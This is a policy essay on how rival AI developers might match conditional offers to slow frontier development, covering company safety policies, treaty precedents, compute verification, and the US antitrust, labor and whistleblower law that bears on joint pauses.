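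OpenAI made the oldest offer in its 2018 charter. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its example of a trigger was a rival with "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

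This goes further than slowing down, because OpenAI would stop competing, and the rival would not have to do anything in return. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and it would never have to act while it was ahead.

In April 2026, Altman (2026) published *Our principles*, which does not include this promise, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before it proceeds. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, supported an international organization that would make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Neither text commits OpenAI to slow down if particular rivals do.

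At Davos in January, Hassabis and Amodei both favored a slower pace. Hassabis also thought he would advocate a pause, which is a smaller step than pausing, if others joined. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, he was asked about every company and every country joining. That condition is about as strict as possible, because a single holdout anywhere would leave it unmet.

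The most specific of these statements is Anthropic's June offer to slow down or pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The company thinks a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. It also says a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it doesn't propose any. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic didn't respond to questions about how such a slowdown or pause would work.

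These offers don't fit together, even if everyone meant them. If Google DeepMind treated Hassabis's answer as company policy, it would wait for every country to join, and Anthropic would wait for Google DeepMind.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The leading companies also publish safety policies, which describe the protections they plan to have before they build or release more dangerous models. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic originally committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time.

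Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic alone to stop training while competitors continued. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described the change more harshly, saying that Anthropic would no longer hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else had released one first.

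Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an account by the person who led the policy's rewrite, points out that earlier versions already warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. It also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for making the promise seem firmer.

Several commitments in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective July 8) depend on competitors. The two that can require a delay concern "highly capable" models. Roughly, these are models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or whose contribution to AI research doubles the rate of AI progress.

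| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
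| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Suppose Anthropic has two careful competitors and a careless one, all about to build highly capable models. Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay would apply, because Anthropic isn't alone in the lead and one competitor isn't careful. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but that leaves the decision to Anthropic. The commitments also concern protections rather than speed, so companies that all had strong protections could still race.

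When OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also said it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared.

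The clause permits weaker safeguards without requiring them, and rivals would at least learn what had happened from the public acknowledgment. But if several companies had such a clause, one careless release could allow all of them to weaken their safeguards. The clause may not last much longer, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The same day, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that new safeguards were guiding the pace of its development.

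Google DeepMind has been less specific. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks* quotes the September 2025 version of its policy, which calls the safety of frontier models a "global public good" and says protections are most effective when the whole industry adopts them. That is a good reason to want rivals to adopt protections, but it doesn't commit Google DeepMind to do anything if they do. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the April 2026 version for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability. Anthropic and OpenAI also decide for themselves whether their rivals have met the conditions in their policies.

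### Why the offers may never meet

Imagine five companies that each announce when they would slow down.

| Company | Slows down if |
|---|---|
| A | two others in the group do |
| B | two others in the group do |
| C | three others in the group do |
| D | all four others in the group do |
| E | a developer outside the group does |

None of the five developers slows down, even though each is willing to under some condition and five press releases saying so would look like broad agreement. E won't slow down because the outside developer hasn't offered anything. D needs four others, so it won't slow down without E. C needs three others but has only A and B, so it won't slow down either. That leaves A and B with only each other, and neither slows down.

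If C were willing to slow down with two others, A, B and C could slow down together. If C kept its original condition but E agreed to slow down with the other four instead of requiring the outside developer to join, all five could slow down. A survey that only counted willing companies would report five out of five in each case.

Anyone who has the companies' offers can find the group with a short procedure:

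1. List every company that has made an offer.
2. For each company, check whether the others on the list are enough to meet its condition.
3. Cross off every company whose condition fails.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the shorter list until no more companies drop out.
5. Announce the companies that remain. They can all slow down together. If none remain, no group can.

In symbols, let *S*₀ be the full list, and let *S*ₖ₊₁ contain each company in *S*ₖ whose condition the rest of *S*ₖ would meet. Stop when *S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ. For the original offers, the lists are

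{A, B, C, D, E} → {A, B, C, D} → {A, B, C} → {A, B} → nobody.

The procedure always finds the largest group that could slow down together. If the members of a group would satisfy one another's conditions, none of them can be the first to drop out, because until then the whole group is still on the list and meets each member's condition. So they all remain at the end.

This proof assumes that an extra participant never makes a company less willing to slow down. But a company might slow down if two rivals did and race if four did, because it could then win easily. In that case, the procedure could remove that company too early and miss a smaller group that would have worked.

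Even compatible offers won't take effect by themselves. In the version where C accepts two others, A, B and C will all keep racing if each waits for two others to slow down first. The procedure finds the group because it starts from the assumption that everyone slows down, then checks whether anyone would refuse. Somebody therefore has to collect the offers, announce the result and get the three companies to start on the same day.

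A trusted outsider could collect the companies' conditions under seal, as escrow agents do with confidential allegations, and announce only the final group of companies that would slow down. If no group formed, the outsider could privately tell one company that a group would form if it agreed to slow down with only two others. But companies that expected such advice might set stricter conditions than they needed at first and relax them only when told to.

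Conditions can also name companies or refer to shares of computing power, and the procedure works the same way. This matters because A might agree to slow down with B and C only if D, its closest rival, joined too. Once the outsider has found a group, its members could sign an assurance contract on those terms, within the limits antitrust law places on agreements between competitors.

### Lessons from climate and nuclear treaties

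Companies' conditions have to match on how much each would slow down, as well as on who else must join. Climate policy has a similar problem. In *Price carbon – I will if you will* (2015), David MacKay and colleagues argued that separate national pledges encourage free riding, and that countries should instead negotiate one carbon price that each would charge if the others did.

The same reasoning applies to the five companies in the earlier examples. Suppose a company that slows down loses 60, but each of the five companies, including itself, gains 20. If a company's promise to slow down binds only itself, it loses 60 and gains 20. If the promise also binds the other four, the company still loses 60 but gains 100, because it gains 20 from each of the five slowdowns.

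Companies could choose a common level by each stating the largest slowdown it would want if everyone did the same, then all adopting the smallest figure. If the answers are 50%, 40%, 40%, 30% and 10%, everyone slows by 10%. No company gains by lying. The company that wants 10% already gets it, and the others can't raise the result. They could only lower it by naming a figure below 10%, which would move the result further from what they want.

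This rule is useful for finding out what companies privately want, but it lets the most reluctant company hold everyone to 10%. The other four could agree to 30% without that company. But if they might do that, the reluctant company has a reason to say 0% and benefit from the safer pace without slowing down itself.

Vague conditions can also stop an offer from taking effect. Before the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen, the European Union offered to raise its planned emissions cut for 2020 from 20% to 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts. The EU never raised the target, and no referee had the power to decide which efforts were comparable. Anthropic's phrase "at or near the frontier" could cause a similar dispute over whether a developer six months behind the leader counts.

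Many treaties take effect only once enough countries have joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed at least 55 countries, including industrialized countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States refused to join, the treaty could not meet the emissions threshold without Russia, which ratified in 2004 after winning European support for its bid to join the World Trade Organization. A threshold based on shares of computing power could give similar leverage to the last large AI company to join.

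The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 sets a stricter condition, because it can take effect only after all 44 named countries ratify it. Several of them haven't, including the United States and China, so it still isn't in force. But its monitoring network is already running and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. AI companies could likewise start building and testing a verification system before they agree on when to slow down.

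### What a usable offer has to specify

An offer is usable if the other companies can tell exactly what they would get and what they would have to do. The example on the right is invented.

| Term | Too vague | Specific enough to match |
|---|---|---|
| What slows, and by how much | "We will slow down" | We will halve the computing power we spend on developing more capable models |
| Trigger | "When the time comes" | The slowdown starts 30 days after the last named company accepts |
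| Named parties | "Others at the frontier" | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI |
| Verification | "In a verifiable manner" | Inspectors get continuous access to listed data centers and records of how the chips are used |
| Adjudicator | None | A three-person panel, chosen in advance, rules on complaints within 14 days |
| Expiry | None | The offer lapses on June 30 if nobody matches it, and the slowdown ends after six months unless everyone renews it |

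A trigger based on what models can do is harder to write than one based on a date. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July 2026, and admits that it has been difficult to put into practice. One problem was whether to count a case where AI tools speed up research dramatically but other factors slow it down, so overall progress stays constant. Anthropic decided not to count it, but a rival with a similar policy could reasonably decide otherwise, and the two companies would then disagree about whether the trigger had been met.

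OpenAI has since suggested a shared measure. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants developers to show that their safeguards are adequate at each of a series of capability thresholds, starting with how well people can monitor a model. It would judge when a model reaches a threshold partly by perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts text. However, the proposal does not specify the first threshold. Perplexity also needs to be combined with other tests, as OpenAI recognizes, because a model can get better at research without getting better at predicting ordinary text.

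The adjudicator should be able to rule that a company has broken its promise, and the offer should specify what the other companies may do next. If they can resume full speed within days of a ruling, a cheater gains less and honest companies risk less by joining. An expiry date also makes it easier for cautious companies to join, since they can leave then without breaking their word. But if the date is too soon, a company might spend the slowdown preparing to speed up as soon as it ends.

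### What inspectors can and can't check

The most detailed plans for verification come from people who want to halt AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². It would also ban keeping more than 16 H100 AI chips (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025), or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities.

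The limit on chips makes the limit on training much easier to enforce. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. Sixteen would then need

10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years, to reach the banned size. Ten thousand would need about three days, so inspectors who visited a large data center once a month could easily miss a banned run. The proposal would therefore start by giving inspectors continuous physical access, while engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips themselves.

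Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips from a small number of suppliers, so governments could track new chips from the factory. The proposal for finding existing chips combines sales records, intelligence work, signs of unusual power consumption, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers.

A partial slowdown is harder to check than a halt. Under a halt, any large training run is a violation, but if companies may still do half as much research, inspectors have to classify every job and add up the totals.

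| Company's promise | How to check it | How a company might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| We have disclosed all our chips | Sales records, power use, inspections | Rent chips through another firm, perhaps abroad |
| We haven't exceeded a limit on training | On-site inspectors and records from the chips | Split a large run into pieces that look unrelated |
| We use most of our computing power to serve customers | Records of which customers used which chips | Have AI agents do research under a friendly customer's account |
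| We aren't looking for better training methods | Interviews and whistleblowers | Test ideas in small experiments |

The boundary between training and ordinary use is also unclear. Much modern training consists of having a model attempt many tasks and rewarding its best attempts, and someone monitoring only the chips can mistake those attempts for customer requests. A thousand AI agents working on a company's next model might also look like a thousand agents working for a bank. Companies could avoid this problem by switching some chips off, since an idle chip uses far less power and inspectors don't need to know what it would have computed, but leaving chips idle would be an expensive way to slow down.

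Research ideas are the hardest to control. If better methods let a company train the same model with a third of the computing power, halving its computing power won't slow it for long. The halt proposal would therefore restrict some research by law. It acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information, and companies may refuse to let inspectors see the code that would show whether they had kept their promise.

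Anthropic distinguishes detecting a violation from the higher standard of verifying that there hasn't been one. It thinks even detection is much harder for AI than for other technologies, because companies can hide training runs more easily than countries can hide missile silos. Its arms-control example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of missiles that inspectors could count. Anthropic notes that such verification systems took decades to build, and thinks AI developers don't have that long.

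Imperfect checks may be enough for a short slowdown if inspectors notice cheating within a few weeks. Hiding a large training run for six months would be harder, because more employees would know about it and any of them could report it.

### Should an offer depend on China?

At Davos, Amodei gave competition with China as the reason for not slowing down. The AI Daily Brief quotes him as saying that "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace".

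The risk that Chinese companies would overtake American ones is a serious reason to include them in an offer. According to an estimate in the halt proposal, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. After a longer American slowdown, companies that had made no commitments could have the most capable models. If they took fewer precautions, or if their government used the models for military advantage, the slowdown could leave everyone less safe.

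But a China condition can also prevent a slowdown that American companies could afford. If they progressed at half speed while Chinese developers kept their current pace, they would lose one month of lead every two months. A six-month lead would last a year. It might last longer if Chinese developers make some of their progress by learning from American models, since they would then have less to learn from. (Companies may have to cut their computing power by more or less than half to progress at half speed.)

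The condition is also convenient for a company that doesn't want to slow down, because no American company can meet it. In the five-company example, E wanted to wait for an outside developer, and that was enough to keep all the others from slowing down. A company that sincerely needs China to join should therefore say which Chinese developers it means, what they would have to do, and how far it would slow down without them.

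Chinese developers also have reasons to be wary of an American offer to slow down. If everyone slows by the same percentage, the companies that are ahead stay ahead, so Chinese companies might see the offer as a way to keep them in second place. They may also worry that foreign inspectors would learn their secrets, or that American companies would return to full speed as soon as it suited them. Transformer argued in January that any agreement based on trusting the United States to keep its side looked unachievable. The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating it.

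American and Chinese developers could both gain from an offer to slow down in stages. American companies could progress at half speed for six months whatever China did, then continue at that speed only if the Chinese developers named in the offer had joined. The first stage would use up three months of the American lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that lead at four to eight months, so one to five months would remain. An independent group could compare the best American and Chinese models every month and end the first stage early if the gap fell below two months.

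Even an agreement with China wouldn't last indefinitely without other countries. According to the halt proposal, the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years unless the agreement covered everyone.

A first agreement might be easier to reach if somebody asked Chinese developers for their conditions. Suppose the outside developer in the example, F, would slow down if all five American companies did. If F joins the list, the matching procedure keeps all six, even though E and F are each waiting for the other. The governments would probably have to take part in asking, because a Chinese company can't admit foreign inspectors without Beijing's permission, and American companies can't promise that Washington will accept the deal.

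## Keeping pledges and agreements within the law

Companies that match one another's conditions and sign an agreement to slow down might break US antitrust law, even if they sincerely fear a catastrophe. Labor law protects many joint protests by staff at work, but often not protests about what their company builds.

### Why a joint pause resembles a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, bans every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal per se (in themselves), regardless of any justification.

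If two AI companies share a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the companies would have a good chance of winning. If they instead agree not to release new models before July, they are restricting output, which is usually illegal per se. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that a coordinated pause looks like the second case, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. He cites NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), in which the Supreme Court wrote that limits on output are "ordinarily condemned" as illegal per se.

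The same case offers AI companies some hope. It concerned limits on televised college football. The NCAA lost, but the Court applied the rule of reason because sports teams can't compete at all without agreeing on some restrictions. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds that judges may also avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, which is true of safety pauses.

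Companies could lose under the rule of reason too. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", since Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public. AI companies would make a similar argument if they said competition forces them to move too fast. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with them because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them.

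Even a company that expects to win may want to avoid years in court. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses. If a court found that a six-month pause had cost 10 million subscribers $1 a month each, the companies would owe $180 million in damages. The Justice Department can also prosecute per se violations as crimes, and convicted executives can go to prison.

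### The coordinated pausing scheme

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023) proposed the most developed plan for a joint pause in *Coordinated Pausing*. It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test the most capable models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, pauses work on similar models and withholds related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
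4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work only once they meet set safety thresholds.

The legal risk depends on what makes the other developers pause in step 3. In the voluntary version, each developer decides for itself under public pressure, which carries little risk because Section 1 applies only to agreements. Companies may watch one another and reach the same decision, as long as they reach it separately.

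In another version, the developers sign a contract that commits all of them to pause when one developer's model fails. This version carries the most legal risk because they would be promising each other to limit their output.

Each developer could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and tell everyone when to pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend, especially if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion. But one company's failed test would still stop work at its rivals. Courts can also treat separate contracts with a shared partner as a single conspiracy if each company signs on the understanding that the others will. An outsider who collected companies' sealed conditions and announced which companies could slow down together would create a similar risk.

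Finally, a law could require the pause. Obeying it would not be a conspiracy, so the antitrust problem would disappear. Informal encouragement from officials wouldn't have the same effect. Oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices argued that federal officials knew and approved, and the Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1940.

### Why credibility creates evidence

Plaintiffs in antitrust cases often have to prove an agreement from fragmentary evidence such as emails and hotel bookings. A well-designed pause would provide much better evidence. As Felstead points out, the commitment, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause work also prove that the companies agreed to it. If five companies named one another in a contract, let inspectors into their data centers and accepted fines for cheating, they could not credibly claim that each had decided to slow down alone.

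A pause without these features would probably be lawful, but it would be fragile because companies would have little reason to trust one another. Unless Congress changes the law, companies have to choose between that and a credible pause that carries serious legal risk.

A public offer to slow down can be legally risky even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, which printed advertising inserts, after its chief executive described on a call with investors how the company would raise prices if its only rival cooperated. The FTC called this an invitation to collude. Anthropic's June offer to slow down if others verifiably did so has a similar structure, but it concerned safety rather than prices, and Anthropic also wanted governments involved. It is uncertain whether a court would treat the two alike.

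### The September lawsuit and Altman's reply

On September 18, six days after Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed a slower pace, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent subscribers nationwide.

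The plaintiffs also cite the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*, because high-ranking employees of several companies signed it. This argument looks weak, since the signers asked the US government to act and antitrust law generally doesn't punish competitors for lobbying together. Even the plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. But the lawsuit shows that a chief scientist's signature can attract legal attention that a junior engineer's would not.

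The September posts are only slightly better evidence. Several executives said they wanted to slow down, but that doesn't mean their companies agreed to do it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that plaintiffs need more than similar behavior to bring a case under Section 1. The case would have been much stronger if, after the posts, all four companies had adopted the same limit on the same day.

Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to let companies hold certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't "need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to start giving the public more confidence in AI safety. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman also promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have.

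Altman is right about the evaluators, since each company can admit them without its rivals' agreement. According to the summary of his view in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also believes that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But Amodei also wanted companies to jointly limit the rate of AI progress, and Altman's reply doesn't make that lawful.

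### Will the agencies or Congress help?

In December 2024, the Justice Department and FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* reports that the agencies opened a joint inquiry on February 23, 2026, to help write new ones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, was among those who asked for safe harbors, meaning descriptions of AI safety work that the agencies would not challenge. By early August the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security.

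The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts in November whether companies need special protection to slow down together. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. One noted that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that agencies could weigh safety against competition after the *Professional Engineers* case.

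New guidance wouldn't stop private plaintiffs or states from suing. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors helped shape the bill now before Congress, describes what happened when the agencies issued guidance on cybersecurity. In April 2014 they announced that antitrust law shouldn't block companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies were still unsure, so Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. Companies can also ask the agencies to review a specific plan, but that often takes months.

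The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in the U.S. Senate on July 23, would go further. It would let companies share information about certain AI dangers and agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI. The dangers include AI that escapes human control, helps build weapons of mass destruction or improves itself in ways that create such risks.

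Companies using the exemption for a slowdown would have to meet several conditions.

- They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing beforehand, but wouldn't need its approval.
- If someone sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith, and that no more than "an insubstantial part" of the agreement had another purpose.
- The attorney general could ask a court to stop a slowdown that was likely to increase the dangers overall. An administration worried about China might argue that an American slowdown would do exactly that.

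The government would have to keep the notice secret, so companies that wanted common knowledge of their agreement would have to publish it themselves.

The bill's supporters don't necessarily want a slowdown. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026), a press release, emphasizes Chinese espionage, and its list of key provisions doesn't mention delays. Google's endorsement is about sharing information and developing standards. The sponsors also promise that the bill prohibits price fixing and dividing markets, but the bill's text explicitly prohibits these only in the part on sharing information. The test of purpose would have to rule out price fixing under cover of a delay.

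The same senators had offered a narrower version ten days earlier as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The amendment's text, in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026), covered exchanging information to coordinate a delay but didn't mention agreements to delay. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation at an earlier stage.

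The Trump administration and its critics both oppose an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's personal opinion that companies asking for exemptions while lobbying for new regulations should be viewed with suspicion. By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also criticize the administration, but call the companies' request a ruse. If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

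Passing the bill would also help reveal what companies want. Today, a company that wants to slow down may hold back because its lawyers advise it to, while one that prefers to race can use antitrust law as an excuse. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which helped organize *Pacing the Frontier*, supports the bill partly because companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

### A pause that includes Europe

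An American exemption wouldn't protect companies in the European Union. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty on economic policy bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

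EU law allows agreements that promote technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary, and enough competition remains. Companies could argue that a pause promotes safe progress. But under the EU's regulation on joint research, which Felstead quotes in his 2025 paper, the benefits to consumers include more research and quicker product launches, and a pause would initially reduce research and delay launches. The Commission published guidance in 2023 on how competitors may cooperate on environmental sustainability, and it could do the same for AI safety.

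### When staff protest together

The National Labor Relations Act protects US employees who act together for their "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled that a company had illegally fired seven machinists for walking out of a bitterly cold workshop.

But the protest must concern the employees' own interests at work. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled against nursing-home staff who had complained to a state hotline about excessive heat, because the staff were worried about the residents rather than themselves. The Supreme Court had earlier allowed a television station to fire technicians who attacked its programs in leaflets that did not mention their labor dispute with the station.

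Engineers who protest only that their company's models endanger the public have the same problem as the nursing-home staff. They would have a better case if they also objected to 80-hour weeks, or argued that automating AI research would eliminate their own jobs. The second argument fits frontier developers unusually well, but it is uncertain whether the Board would accept it. The case for protecting a walkout to pressure the government is weaker still, because in 2008 the Board's general counsel took the view that the act doesn't protect people who leave work over political issues their employer can't control.

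Legal protection also depends on how people stop work. The researchers' walkout proposed in May would let signers come to work and do only safety research. Unless the employer agreed, that would probably count as a partial strike, which the law doesn't protect. Repeated short strikes can also lose protection, so a walkout divided into stages is safer if it's continuous. Even in a protected strike over working conditions, a company may hire permanent replacements. It can't fire the strikers, though, and has to offer them suitable jobs as these open up.

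The act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgment to hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees. A title such as "lead" doesn't determine whether someone is a supervisor. Managing 50 AI agents doesn't make a researcher one, because agents aren't employees. The law also excludes managers who set company policy, a group that probably includes chief scientists. Many of the people whose signatures would most impress their colleagues therefore have less protection than other staff.

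California law also bars employers from using the threat of dismissal to control employees' political activity, which probably includes signing a petition to the government in their own time. This makes signing a statement like *Pacing the Frontier* legally safer for staff there than demanding that their employer slow down.

### Reporting a danger

SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, took effect in January 2026. It bans frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers, and from using contracts to silence them. Non-disparagement terms therefore can't stop these employees from making a protected report.

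SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover an engineer who only trains models. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or a model that evades control. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists.

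Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If a company punishes a covered employee, she can sue, and the company may have to pay her legal fees.

Saying that AI development is too fast wouldn't normally meet these conditions. SB 53 probably protects a safety researcher who tells the attorney general that her company skipped a test it had publicly promised to run, but it doesn't protect her if she posts that the whole industry should halve its pace. Other Californian employees can rely on the state's general whistleblower law if they report what they reasonably believe is a legal violation.

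At the federal level, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with supporters from both parties, including Hawley. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a serious danger from AI. Employers couldn't make them waive these rights, and a fired whistleblower could get their job back with double back pay. This bill also lapses if Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

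### Legal exposure of each device

The table is based on US law without a new exemption. A plan's details can change its risk considerably, so organizers should consult a lawyer before launching it.

| Device | Main legal exposure | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential staff survey | Low, unless respondents disclose company secrets | Ask about views, not unreleased models or plans |
| Joint statement by staff | Low under antitrust law, but some employers may be free to fire signers | Address the government and sign outside working hours |
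| Staff pledge to stop work | Labor law may not protect a protest about public safety, and doesn't protect supervisors | Include demands about working conditions, and stop all work continuously |
| Refund bonus for staff | The company may sue the sponsor for interfering with its employment contracts | Get legal advice first, and take no money from rival companies |
| Report of a specific danger | Retaliation, if the employee or recipient falls outside SB 53 | Report to the state attorney general or another protected recipient |
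| Slowdown by one company | Little under Section 1 | Decide alone and record the reasons |
| Public conditional offer by a company | The FTC may treat it as an invitation to collude | Ask the government to set or supervise the terms |
| Shared auditor or outside matchmaker | Courts may infer an agreement between rivals | Use objective tests, and ask the Justice Department for a review first |
| Pledge among companies to slow down, with or without a refund bonus | High: possible per se illegality, triple damages and prosecution | Seek a law that permits or requires the slowdown |

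## Judging whether stated caution is real

Antitrust law gives AI companies a respectable reason not to slow down together, so their continued racing doesn't prove that they want to race. The heads of four rival companies endorsed a slower pace on September 12, 2026, but that doesn't prove much about what they want either, because doing so was popular and didn't require any of them to slow down.

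### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if it requires no sacrifice to send, binds nobody and is hard to check. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. If two companies plan to run a safety test together and one says it will be ready on Tuesday, the other can believe it, because neither gains from a mix-up. A promise to slow down is less believable, because a company that intends to race also benefits if its rivals believe the promise.

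A costly signal is an act that would be too burdensome for someone who didn't hold the stated preference, but less burdensome for someone who did. The economist Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 with the example of job applicants, who can use education to show their ability if studying is harder for less able people.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that looking cautious is worth 40 to a company because regulators, customers and recruits reward it. Any company that delays for a long time loses progress worth 60, but one that wants a slower pace values the extra time for safety work at 30. That company gains 10 overall by delaying, while one that only wants to look cautious would lose 20. If a company delays, we can therefore infer that it wants a slower pace.

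Now suppose a company loses 10 by delaying briefly, the sincere company values the extra time at 5, and people reward the delay as generously as before. Both companies gain by delaying, so observers can no longer tell from the delay which one is sincere.

We can put rough numbers on how far to update. Say we start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a company sincerely wants a joint slowdown. If 90% of sincere companies and 80% of insincere ones would endorse a popular essay, an endorsement raises that chance only to

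0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%.

If 50% of sincere companies and 10% of insincere ones would accept a long delay, then seeing a company accept one raises the probability that it is sincere from an assumed 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%.

Four questions help to estimate these percentages for a real statement or act:

1. What does it cost, compared with what the company would have done anyway?
2. Does it bind the company if nobody else joins?
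3. Can outsiders check it?
4. Does the speaker gain from it in some other way?

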